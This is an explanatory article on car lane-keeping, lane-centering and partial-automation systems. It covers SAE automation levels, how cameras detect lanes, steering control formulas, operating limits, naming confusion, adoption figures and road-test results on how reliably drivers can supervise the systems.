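# Lane-Keeping and Steering Assistance in Cars (Transverse Guidance Assist Systems) and the Limits of Driver Supervision

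## What steering assistance does and what it leaves to the driver

Steering assistance helps keep a car in its lane while a human driver stays responsible for the driving. The simplest systems alert the driver when the car strays. Others briefly turn the wheel to bring it back, and the most capable steer continuously on suitable roads. Engineers also call the field lateral guidance or transverse guidance, a literal translation of the German *Querführung*. Most new cars in the United States and China now have at least one such system.

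The driver has to notice when the steering is wrong and correct it, often within a second or two. Much of the dispute over these systems is about whether people can do that reliably.

### One drifting car

A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m motorway lane, has about 0.85 m of room on each side. If the driver looks down at a phone on a straight stretch at 100 km/h and the car starts to drift right at 0.4 m per second, its wheels will reach the line in about two seconds, after the car has travelled about 60 m.

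A car with only lane departure warning leaves all the steering to the driver. When the car nears or crosses the line, the seat or steering wheel vibrates, or a chime sounds. The alert comes only when the turn signal is off, Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. The weakness of a warning is that many drivers in lane departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated.

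Lane departure prevention acts at about the same moment, but it brakes lightly or makes a small steering correction to turn the car back into the lane. The intervention then ends. If the driver is still reading the phone, the car may well drift out again, and Mueller cautions that even systems that intervene will probably need some follow-up from the driver.

Lane centering normally keeps the car from starting to drift. It steers continuously, making small corrections to hold the car near the middle of the lane. On a good stretch of road, the driver could read a phone for ten seconds and nothing would happen. This is comfortable for the driver, but it also encourages a habit of looking away from the road.

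*Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, distinguishes two steering functions by how long they act. Lane departure prevention gives "momentary" support, and lane centering gives "sustained" support. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the well-known "levels" of automation, does not count warnings and brief corrections as driving automation because, unlike continuous steering, they do not change what the driver has to do.

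### Adding speed control, and taking the hands away

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. Combined with lane centering, which controls the car's position in its lane, it provides partial automation, sold under names such as Ford BlueCruise and Nissan ProPILOT Assist. The driver then has no routine work for hands or feet and is left to supervise. Transport Canada's *Active driving assistance* warns consumers twice that "this is not an automated driving system".

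Some versions require the driver to keep hold of the wheel. Among the cars compared in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the Nissan and Tesla systems required this, while Ford's and General Motors' allowed hands-free driving under certain conditions. Nissan has since released a hands-free version too. Hands-free drivers must still watch the road. IIHS's rating protocol describes the driver's duty as keeping their eyes on the road and their hands either on the wheel or ready to grab it. A driver with a hand on the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way, whereas a hands-free driver has to see the error and then reach for the wheel.

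### Who steers, who watches and who is the fallback

Steering assistance sits at the bottom of SAE's scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The scale divides driving into three tasks: controlling the car's motion, watching for and responding to traffic and obstacles, and acting as the fallback. The fallback takes over or brings the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

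| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (including lane departure warning and prevention) | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 (lane centering *or* adaptive cruise control) | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (both together) | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond to a request to take over |

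An automation level describes the role the design gives the driver, not how well the car steers. A system could hold its lane flawlessly for a thousand kilometres and still be Level 2 because its maker relies on the driver to monitor the road. The driver keeps this role even when neglecting it. In an example from SAE International, someone who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

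The large step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the driver no longer has to watch the road while the system is operating. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 "automated lane keeping systems". It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which in effect restricted the systems to traffic jams, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must stay seated, belted and available, and the system must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving, with a standard allowance of ten seconds for the handover.

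In an example SAE International gives for Level 1, a camera fails in a car with lane centering, so the system can no longer find the lane markings. The steering support switches off as a message appears in the centre console, and the driver must resume steering immediately. Under Regulation 157, a driver who was not expected to be watching the road gets ten seconds, but the supervising driver gets none because he or she is assumed to have been watching already.

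### Limits, overrides and failures

Every system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, describes two older systems. On the 2018 and 2019 Nissan Rogue, lane centering worked at 37 mph (60 km/h) and above, and at lower speeds only when there was a vehicle ahead to follow. BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, on cars from 2013 to 2017, worked from about 40 mph and could also follow another vehicle at lower speeds. Makers intend such systems for motorways and similar roads, but neither of these used satellite positioning to restrict its use to those roads. A driver could switch the system on where it was not designed to be used, and was then the only safeguard. Other makers do restrict where their systems work. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, was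 initially for freeways that the company had already mapped.

A driver overrides the system when their steering, braking or accelerating takes precedence over it. The system's response depends on the brand. IIHS reports that BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centering the car. A driver who moves over slightly to give a lorry more room therefore keeps the assistance in a Ford but loses it in a Tesla. People who change or borrow cars need to know how the system in each one responds.

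In a takeover, the driver resumes control from the system. The driver may be responding to a request from the car or may have seen trouble coming. Takeovers are more difficult when the system has already stopped working without alerting the driver.

That last case is a silent failure, in which the system stops steering or steers wrongly without warning the driver. The term is broader than "system failure" in the SAE document, which means a malfunction and explicitly excludes brief lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. If lane centering follows an old, half-erased line for two seconds and then finds the right one again, that is not a system failure under SAE's definition, and the car may have no fault to report. If the car gives no warning, the driver has to notice the error by sight or by feel.

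### A muddle of names

Product names are a poor guide to what a system does. An appendix to the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) lists names used in educational materials and owner's manuals. "Lane Tracing Assist" appears under four functions: warning, brief correction, lane centering and partial automation. "Lane Keeping Assist" appears under the first two, "Lane Keeping Assist System" under lane centering, and "Lane Assist Technology" under three functions. Official sources also mix up the terms. Transport Canada describes partial automation as adaptive cruise control plus "lane keeping assistance", but then describes a car that stays in the centre of its lane, which is lane centering.

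"Autosteer" is Tesla's name for lane centering, but people also use it loosely for other makes, and farmers use it for tractors. The most confusing pair of terms may be "lane keeping assist" and "automated lane keeping system". Lane keeping assist usually means a system that nudges the car at the lane line and requires the driver to stay fully engaged in driving. An automated lane keeping system is the Level 3 system covered by Regulation 157, which lets the driver do something else.

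*Clearing the Confusion* (2022), by AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE, proposes one plain name for each function: "lane departure warning", "lane keeping assistance" for the brief correction, "lane centering assistance", and "active driving assistance" for partial automation. The group asked carmakers to adopt these terms but not to give up their brand names, so buyers still see the brand name first.

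### How common the systems are

In the United States the older functions are close to universal in new cars, and continuous steering has spread fast. PARTS gives these shares of vehicles built for each model year:

| Function | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 12.6% | 62.1% | 92.5% |
| Lane departure prevention | 1.4% | 49.6% | 86.3% |
| Lane centering | 0.8% | 18.1% | 53.9% |
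| Partial automation | 0% | 4.9% | 33.8% |

The figures come from nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market, a group that excludes Tesla, Nissan and BMW. The 2023 column covers only vehicles built by the end of July. The carmakers decided for themselves which models met each definition. The table is best read as a good picture of the trend and a rough estimate of the level. It counts equipment and doesn't measure how often drivers switch it on.

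Adoption is further along in China. *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (Tang, 2026) cites an industry ministry official who put the share of passenger cars with Level 2 systems at 70.5% so far in 2026. Navigation-guided assistance, in which the car also follows a planned route, had reached 34.2%. China Daily reported a Level 2 share of 62.58% for January to July 2025, citing the same ministry.

Level 3 systems are comparatively rare. Mercedes-Benz was the first to offer one to American consumers, in the 2024 model year, and China's first Level 3 models began driving in designated areas in 2026. Most people who buy a car that can steer itself must therefore still supervise it.

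Cars last a long time, so new features take years to become common on the road. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, cites an estimate by the Highway Loss Data Institute that by 2029 about 24% of registered US vehicles will have adaptive cruise control with lane centering.

### An old worry about automation

A driver using lane centering has less to do but must be ready to take over fully at any moment. According to the Universität der Bundeswehr München's *ADAS Lateral Control*, the driver's awareness of the situation falls as the support grows, leaving the driver insufficiently prepared to take back the steering when the system fails or reaches its limits.

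The worry about leaving people to supervise automation is much older than steering assistance. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She described a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of checking that the machine is working.

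Bainbridge gave several reasons why this leftover job is hard. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. An expert who has spent months monitoring may therefore take over like a novice, overcorrect, and make the process oscillate. Yet takeovers usually happen when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. An operator in continuous control also keeps track of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Someone who takes over needs time to build that understanding, and if they must act quickly, they act on very little information.

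Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator will not closely check equipment that has worked well for a long time. Because automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct, Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

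How much of this applies to cars is debatable. The paper draws on other researchers' studies of operators and contains no evidence about driving. Most drivers still steer by hand on ordinary streets, so the point about fading skills is weaker for them than for control-room operators, at least while drivers use the systems mainly on motorways. A road also offers more to look at than a steady dial, and a driver who is actually watching it has much of the up-to-date understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operator lacks.

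Timing, though, makes manual takeover harder in a car. Bainbridge thought it workable where the operator could leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge concluded that a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, the process should not be built. A steering error at motorway speed is a failure of this fast kind, but partial automation relies on the driver to correct it.

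## How a car finds its lane and steers, and where this stops working

Lane centering is a series of steps that the car repeats many times a second, and a steering error can begin at any of them. A camera takes a picture, and software finds the lane lines in it. From the lines, the software works out where the car is in its lane and which way it is pointing. It then picks a path and sends a request to the power steering, which turns the wheels. Each step relies on the one before, so if the software mistakes a tar seam for a lane line, the car will follow the seam even if every later step works perfectly.

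### Finding the lines

Most systems rely on a camera behind the top of the windscreen. *Vision-based Driver Assistance Systems* (Horgan, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes how software processes each picture. The software first checks that the picture is usable, which requires a clean lens, enough light and a correctly aimed camera. It then cuts out the part that shows the road, reduces the noise and divides the image into areas such as road and sky. Older software picked out the lane lines by their edges, colour and curve. Cameras for high-speed functions can take 60 pictures a second, so a car at 100 km/h travels about half a metre between pictures.

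A tracker, often a Kalman filter, then smooths the result over time. The Kalman filter predicts where the line should appear next and blends that prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. This lets the car follow the lane across a short gap in the paint, but it also keeps the line in the estimate for a moment after the line has really ended.

In recent cars, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures of roads usually finds the lane lines. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracy above 97% for such networks on TuSimple, a standard test set. The remaining errors cluster where the weather is bad, the light is poor or the markings are unusual, so a driver may meet none for hours and then several within a few minutes.

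Much of the trouble comes from the paint. It fades, snow or spray covers it, or low sun washes it out of the camera image. Pale paint on pale concrete can be hard to detect even in good weather. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025), by Wang, Wang and much of the same team, describes a car using lane centering (called "lane keeping assist" in the paper) on a white road with white lines. The car wandered 0.4 m to the right of centre and then 0.8 m to the left, almost out of its lane, while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver took over.

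Steering systems can also mistake other things for lane markings. *Limitations*, a page in the openpilot manual, lists tar marks, shadows, road cracks and temporary construction markings. Openpilot is open-source steering software, developed by comma.ai, that owners can add to many cars. It no longer uses lane lines to steer. Its network learned from human driving and outputs the path a person would probably take. Yet comma.ai still lists worn, missing and crossing markings among the conditions that can disrupt the steering, so a car evidently needs a clearly marked road even when its software doesn't explicitly look for lines.

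### Offset, heading and curvature

The software next condenses the lines into three numbers. The offset *e* is how far the car is to the left of the lane centre, in metres. The heading *ψ* is the angle by which the car points to the left of the lane's direction, in radians. The curvature *κ* is one divided by the radius of the bend, and it is positive for a left-hand bend. At a distance *x* ahead, the lane centre then lies to the left of the car's nose by roughly

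*y*(*x*) = −*e* − *ψx* + ½*κx*²

and the software looks for the values of *e*, *ψ* and *κ* that best fit the lines in the picture.

Small angles matter in this formula. Fifty metres ahead, a bend with a radius of 800 m shifts the lane centre sideways by about 1.6 m, and a heading error of half a degree shifts it by 0.44 m. A camera that sits slightly crooked after a repair therefore produces a steady error unless the car recalibrates it.

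Hills also make it harder to work out where the lane goes. A single picture gives angles but not distances, so the software has to assume a shape for the road, most simply that it is flat. From a camera 1.3 m above a flat road, a mark 50 m ahead lies about 1.5 degrees below the horizon. If the nose of the car dips by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the same mark appears to be 75 m away. On a crest, the road ahead drops out of view, so the software has to estimate the bend beyond from only a short piece of line.

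### Choosing a path

On an ordinary stretch of road, the path is the middle of the lane. The path is harder to determine where the middle is ambiguous. At an exit the right-hand line turns away from the lane, at a merge it disappears, and in a work zone old and new lines may cross. If the software always aims for the midpoint between two lines, a right-hand line that moves 2 m further out at an exit shifts the target 1 m to the right, and the car starts to follow it.

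A better plan is to keep a fixed distance from whichever line has not changed. Wang and colleagues recorded a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moving 0.4 m to the left in a merge before its lane centering switched off. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the centre where the road split. They suspect that Ford's software follows the unchanged left-hand line. This is an outsiders' guess, and the two cars were on different stretches of road, so it is weak evidence that one brand is better than the other.

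Some systems also use the vehicle ahead as a guide. Mercedes-Benz states in an owner's manual that its Active Steering Assist uses vehicles ahead and lane markings as references, depending on speed. This helps in a queue, where the next car may hide the lane markings, but it also makes the steering depend on the path another driver takes.

The middle of the lane is also not always the best place to be. The human drivers in Wang and colleagues' data tended towards the inside of a bend and moved away from oncoming vehicles when there was room. Lane centering mostly held the middle, although the researchers note that Tesla's Full Self-Driving already shifts away from large vehicles. A car that passes uncomfortably close to a lorry may therefore be working as designed.

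### A simple steering law

Once it has a path, the car needs a rule that turns the three numbers into a steering angle. Makers do not publish theirs, but a textbook version shows the principle:

*δ* = (*L* + *Kv*²)*κ* − *k*₁*e* − *k*₂*ψ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Angle of the front wheels, positive to the left | Result of the formula |
| *L* | Distance between front and rear axles | 2.8 m |
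| *K* | Extra steering angle the car needs as it corners harder | 0.003 rad per m/s² |
| *v* | Speed | 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) |
| *κ* | Curvature of the lane | 1/800 per m |
| *e* | Offset to the left of the lane centre | 0.3 m |
| *ψ* | Heading to the left of the lane's direction | 0.5° (0.0087 rad) |
| *k*₁ | Strength of the correction for offset | 0.002 rad per m |
| *k*₂ | Strength of the correction for heading | 0.16 |

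The term with *κ* is feedforward, the steering angle that the bend requires even if the car is perfectly placed. In the example, it is 0.37 degrees at the front wheels, or about 5.5 degrees at the steering wheel if the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels. The terms with *e* and *ψ* are feedback, which corrects errors that have already appeared. The offset reduces the steering wheel angle by about 0.5 degrees, and the heading reduces it by another 1.2.

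Feedback on the offset alone would make the car weave. A car left of the centre would steer right until it got there, arrive still pointing right, cross to the other side and do the same in reverse. The heading term straightens the car as it approaches the centre.

The formula also shows how a modest error in measuring the bend becomes a large error in position. Suppose the software estimates the curvature 20% too low. The feedforward term is then too small, and the feedback makes up the difference only after the car has drifted outwards. With the numbers above, the car settles about 0.64 m from the centre of a 3.5 m lane, where a centred car has only 0.85 m to spare on each side. Real controllers usually add a further term that grows while an offset persists, but a short bend may end before this term has corrected the error.

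Wang and colleagues found that cars with lane centering run towards the outside of bends, and further out in tighter bends. They fitted a straight line to the data, with a constant offset of 0.214 m and a slope of −8.327 against curvature. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. In a bend with a radius of 167 m, which is very tight for a fast road, the slope adds only about 5 cm, too little to explain the far larger errors they show in individual bends.

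### From the request to the tyres

The controller requests either a steering angle or a torque from the electric power steering. The steering motor is strong enough to overpower a driver, so suppliers cap the torque that assistance functions can request, and type-approval rules also limit steering force and sideways acceleration. These limits protect the driver from a violent turn in the wrong direction, but they also mean the car may be unable to take a bend that the software has measured correctly.

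Wang and colleagues work out what a bend demands. They treat the required steering torque *T* as proportional to the sideways acceleration that the road's banking does not supply:

*T* = *K*ₐ(*v*²/*R* − *gr*)

*R* is the radius of the bend, *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), *r* is the banking angle in radians and *K*ₐ is a constant for the car. On a flat road, twice the speed takes four times the torque. The torque also has to build up as fast as the bend tightens. At constant speed and constant banking,

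d*T*/d*t* ≈ *K*ₐ*v*³ × d(1/*R*)/d*x*

where d(1/*R*)/d*x* is how much the curvature increases per metre of road. The speed now appears cubed, so twice the speed takes eight times the rate of build-up. Going from 100 to 130 km/h on the same flat bend raises the required torque by 69% and the required rate by 120%. A bend that begins abruptly can defeat a system that would have coped with the same radius after a gentler start.

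In their example, again with the Ioniq 5, the car's sideways acceleration rose too slowly to match a sharp left-hand bend, and the car ended up 1.2 m to the right of centre. In a 3.5 m lane, that would put its right-hand wheels well over the line. They tentatively attribute this to limits on torque or steering speed. Mercedes-Benz similarly tells owners that the available steering torque is limited and will sometimes not be enough to keep the vehicle in its lane.

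The last limit is tyre grip. Dry asphalt allows a sideways acceleration of around 9 m/s², packed snow perhaps 2 or 3, and ice about 1. The 800 m bend in the example requires 0.96 m/s² at 100 km/h, which is easy on a dry road but nearly all that ice allows. Once the front tyres slide, the controller cannot correct the growing offset by steering more. Strong crosswind and low tyre pressure also disturb the steering, and carmakers mention both.

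### When a brief correction begins

Lane centering applies its steering law all the time, however small the offset. Lane departure prevention uses the same camera and motor but acts only when triggered. The simplest trigger is distance to the line, for example when the wheels come within 0.2 m of it. Another is the time to line crossing, which on a straight road is the distance to the line divided by the speed at which the car is drifting towards it.

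| Sideways drift | Time left with a trigger at 0.2 m | Distance left with a trigger at 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.2 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.4 m |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.7 m |

These thresholds are illustrative, but they show the compromise. A distance trigger leaves very little time when the drift is fast. To stop a drift of 0.7 m/s within 0.2 m, the car has to accelerate sideways at about 1.2 m/s², compared with 0.1 m/s² for a drift of 0.2 m/s. A time trigger reacts sooner, but at 0.7 m/s it would act when the car had moved only 15 cm from the centre. A driver deliberately moving over to avoid a pothole would find this annoying and might switch the system off.

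In a bend, the time to line crossing also depends directly on curvature, so *Evaluation of Lane Departure Correction Systems Using a Stochastic Driver Model* (2017) describes each departure by the distance to the lane edge, the speed and the curvature. If a driver holds the wheel straight as the 800 m bend begins, the car is at first parallel to the lane and has no sideways drift. Dividing the distance to the line by the drift speed therefore gives an infinite time, but the wheels will reach the line in about 1.3 seconds.

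Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tests these corrections with lane centering switched off. Under its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2025), the test car drifts towards a road edge at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s while travelling at 50 to 100 km/h. Other runs add an oncoming or overtaking car or motorcycle. The driver must also be able to override the system. To earn points, the system must, among other conditions, let a steering robot hold the wheel against it with no more than 3 newton metres of torque, plus a tolerance of 0.5, and stop opposing the driver within a second once the car is parallel to the line.

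Testers do all this on dry, high-grip asphalt with clear markings, and they avoid driving towards or away from direct sun. The carmaker predicts a pass or fail for every combination of speeds, and the laboratory checks a random sample, typically three from the standard range and two from the extended range for each scenario. Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's own data from real roads for performance in conditions that make the lane harder to detect. A good score is therefore fair evidence about when the system steps in and how strongly it corrects, but much weaker evidence about how it performs on a wet night with worn lane markings.

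### Broken systems and working systems out of their depth

Any component in the chain can fail. The camera may stop sending pictures, for example, or the steering motor may lose power. Cars are fairly good at detecting such faults, since a missing signal is easy to recognise. In the white-on-white example, the camera, software and steering all worked as designed but could not handle the road. Engineers deal with the two problems under separate standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a fault.

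The second kind seems to make up a large part of what drivers meet. In the paper that introduced their dataset, Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60% of the recorded disengagements to poor visibility, such as faded markings or low contrast between paint and road, which repairing the car would not fix.

When the software's confidence falls, it can hand the steering back to the driver. In Mercedes-Benz's "passive mode", which starts if the car cannot properly detect lane markings or vehicles ahead, the symbol flashes and then turns from green to grey, and the steering support stops. But the software can also have high confidence in a false line. This causes a silent failure, in which the symbol stays green because the car has no independent measurement to check the line against. Mercedes-Benz warns that faulty detection may "cause unexpected steering interventions", and comma.ai gives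 a similar warning for openpilot.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) scores a car's warnings the same way for bad conditions, a blocked sensor and a failed sensor. In each case, the car earns points for changing its status display and for adding a sound or a vibration when the assistance drops away. This makes sense for the driver, who has to respond the same way to all three. But these warnings can't help if the car hasn't detected the problem.

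### Limits the car enforces and limits the maker prints

The software enforces some limits of an operational design domain by refusing to run outside them. Other limits are only advice in the owner's manual. Ford's BlueCruise shows how much the enforced limits can vary within one car. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two fatal crashes, sets out the system's limits. The BlueCruise columns below describe the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The Mercedes-Benz column comes from the manual for Active Steering Assist. The last column covers lane departure prevention and comes from a Seat Leon manual on ManualsLib's *Lane Assist* page.

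| | BlueCruise, hands-free | BlueCruise, hands on the wheel | Mercedes-Benz lane centering | Seat lane departure prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 80 mph (129 km/h) | Up to 113 mph (182 km/h) | Up to 210 km/h | Above about 55 km/h |
| Roads | Mapped limited-access highways only | No restriction by road type | Printed cautions about narrow, winding roads, junctions and roundabouts | Printed advice to use it only on large, well-maintained roads |
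| Guide | Visible lines on both sides | Visible lines on both sides | Lane lines or vehicles ahead | Detected lane lines |

The hands-free mode is more restricted than the hands-on mode. Ford allows it only in what it calls Blue Zones, which are highways with dedicated entry and exit ramps, detailed maps, and acceptable lane widths and bends. The hands-on mode is not restricted by road type, and its maximum speed is 33 mph higher. If a hands-free driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to the hands-on mode, which continues to assist with steering but requires the driver to hold the wheel. Both modes have minimum requirements for lane width and bend radius, so either may be unavailable on narrow or twisting lanes.

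The NTSB found that a work zone does not by itself switch off hands-free BlueCruise. Closed or narrowed lanes typically switch it off, but if the lanes are unchanged and only the speed limit is lower, it keeps steering as before.

The Seat manual clearly distinguishes the limits that Lane Assist enforces from those left to the driver. The system is unavailable at low speed, on tight bends and where it has detected no lines. The manual also instructs drivers to keep to "large, well-maintained motorways and highways" and suggests that they consider switching the system off in bad weather, on poor surfaces and in road works, but the system enforces neither. The suggestion about switching off is on page 239, which a driver is unlikely to consult when approaching road works.

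Mercedes-Benz lists more conditions, including glare, heavy spray, strong shadows, a dirty windscreen, markings that change quickly, very tight bends, toll stations and low tyre pressure. Several of these can also put the system into passive mode, so it may enforce a limit on one day and leave the same condition to the driver on another, depending on whether the software detects the problem. The system can stop steering when its sensors find no lines, but it cannot detect that they have found the wrong ones.

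Some limits are not stated in the owner's manual. Above 65 mph, the Ford Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that has been stationary since the sensors first detected it. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. According to the NTSB, the manual contains general warnings about the system but does not mention this restriction. The restriction concerns speed rather than steering, but the driver has to supervise both at once.

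### Early road tests

In 2018 IIHS published one of the first careful comparisons of lane centering, testing a BMW 5-series, a Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a Volvo S90 and two Teslas. Its engineers chose situations that had worried staff during earlier drives. According to Green Car Reports, each car drove through three curves and over three hills on public roads, six times each, for a total of 18 runs on curves and 18 on hills.

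The Tesla results show how much two versions of one product can differ. InsuranceNewsNet's *How Teslas fared in tests of driver-assist systems* gives these figures for runs in which the car stayed in its lane:

| Car | Curves | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Model 3 (Autopilot 8.1) | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| 2016 Model S (Autopilot 7.1) | 17 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The difference on curves is a single run, which is too small to be meaningful. The difference on hills is far too large to be luck, but all 18 runs were over the same three hills, so they are weak evidence about hills in general. Both cars had "Autopilot", and a driver who learned to trust it in the Model 3 would have trusted it far too much in the older car.

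AAA, the American motoring association, counted problems over long distances. It tested four cars in 2018 and systems from five manufacturers in 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that the 2020 cars covered 4,000 miles (about 6,400 km) and had a problem every 8 miles on average, and that researchers saw little change from the earlier round. Steering was the weaker half of partial automation at that time, as 73% of the errors on public roads were lane departures or erratic positions within the lane, according to Augusta Free Press' *AAA research finds driving assistance systems do less to assist drivers*.

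### Newer tests in traffic

For AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers drove five 2024 models on busy Los Angeles freeways for five days in October 2024. They covered 1,708 miles (2,749 km) in just under 81 hours, at an average of 21 mph. The cars travelled the same routes at the same times, and the drivers rotated between them because people differ in what they will tolerate. Drivers pressed a button whenever a system behaved abnormally or unsafely, or when they had to take over.

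The drivers recorded 533 such events. The most common were 199 poor responses to vehicles cutting in, followed by 151 cases of poor lane centering, about one every 11 miles. The lane-centering cases ranged in severity from driving off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles, and the driver intervened in 110 of them. AAA thinks surrounding traffic may have hidden the lane markings.

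Three of the cars (a Honda, a Mazda and a Volkswagen) required hands on the wheel, and two (a Ford and a Lexus) allowed hands-free driving.

| | Hands on the wheel, 3 cars | Hands-free, 2 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,020 miles | 689 miles |
| Poor lane centering | 121 (every 8.4 miles) | 30 (every 22.9 miles) |
| Driver intervened because of it | 90 (every 11.3 miles) | 20 (every 34.4 miles) |
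| Lane centering or adaptive cruise control switched off | 47 | 10 |
| Request to put hands back on the wheel | Does not apply | 126 (every 5.5 miles) |

The hands-free cars steered better, and the choice of road does not explain the difference, since all five cars drove the same mapped freeways. In the headline comparison, drivers of hands-on cars met problems of all kinds three times as often, but this leaves out the hands-free cars' 126 requests for the driver to take hold of the wheel. AAA excluded them because the car keeps steering and because hands-on cars have no equivalent. If the requests are counted as events, the hands-free cars had one event every 3.1 miles and the hands-on cars one every 2.3, a much smaller gap. A timely request is far better than an error without warning, but it still required the driver to act, often where markings were worn or on curves at higher speed. The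 test included only two hands-free models, so the difference may also be partly due to those particular cars.

AAA also noticed that in some cars the icons and sounds announcing a deactivation were easy to miss, particularly when the driver was looking at the road. A driver who is supervising as instructed may therefore be slow to notice that the steering assistance has stopped.

The increase from one event every 8 miles in 2020 to one every 3.2 miles in 2025 does not show that the systems got worse, because the driving conditions changed. Slow, dense traffic produces many more cut-ins and stops per mile than open road, and AAA counted events such as a failure to move off again after stopping. The change in conditions could also explain much of the fall in lane centering's share of problems, from 73% to 28%. The two tests have only one broad finding in common, which is that a driver using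 these systems has to correct the steering several times on a long trip.

### Measurements from many cars

The OpenLKA dataset covers more cars than either of these programmes. Three drivers rented 19 models at Tampa airport and recorded 323 hours, using lane centering wherever they could. Volunteers in other regions added 66 hours, much of it ordinary human driving, for a total of 389 hours and 62 models. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and estimated the car's position in its lane without interfering with the car. It also recorded messages from the car's network, including whether lane centering was on.

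Wang and colleagues found that the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre on fairly straight roads with clear lines. Steering this good helps to explain why people come to trust it. In the failures Wang and colleagues illustrate, the car was 0.4 to 1.2 m off centre. They count a deviation over 0.25 m as significant, and one over 0.65 m, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. Faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were the main conditions in these failures, and combinations of them often pushed the car more than 0.8 m off centre.

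The team also trained a statistical model to predict failures from road conditions. In that model, the risk rises markedly when the radius of a bend falls below about 167 m, and reliability typically declines above 60.7 mph (98 km/h). These thresholds are rough. The team built the training data by selecting failures and adding a similar amount of normal driving, so the model can rank dangerous conditions but cannot estimate how often lane centering fails per thousand kilometres. The reference for the car's position comes from a camera with a neural network, which poor visibility can also mislead. One car model, the Ioniq 5, supplied almost 15% of all the hours.

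### A standard bend

Euro NCAP now has a repeatable test for steering in curves. In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), the car enters an S-bend on a fully marked lane with lane centering and adaptive cruise control on, and the driver tries not to influence the steering. The first turn has a radius of 787 m and the second 374 m. Dividing the square of the speed by the radius gives the sideways acceleration that each turn requires on a flat surface:

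| Speed | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 0.4 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 80 km/h | 0.6 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 100 km/h | 1.0 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 130 km/h | 1.7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |

At each speed, the car earns a full point for staying inside the lines through both turns. It earns half a point if it holds the first turn, crosses a line in or after the second, and then steers back towards the lane or parallel to it, as long as at least one tyre stays in the lane. The car may slow down on its own, and a well-designed system will do so at 130 km/h, where the second turn requires nearly five times the acceleration that it does at 60 km/h. Euro NCAP expects cars to keep guiding the driver in the right direction even in corners where they can't hold the centre of the lane.

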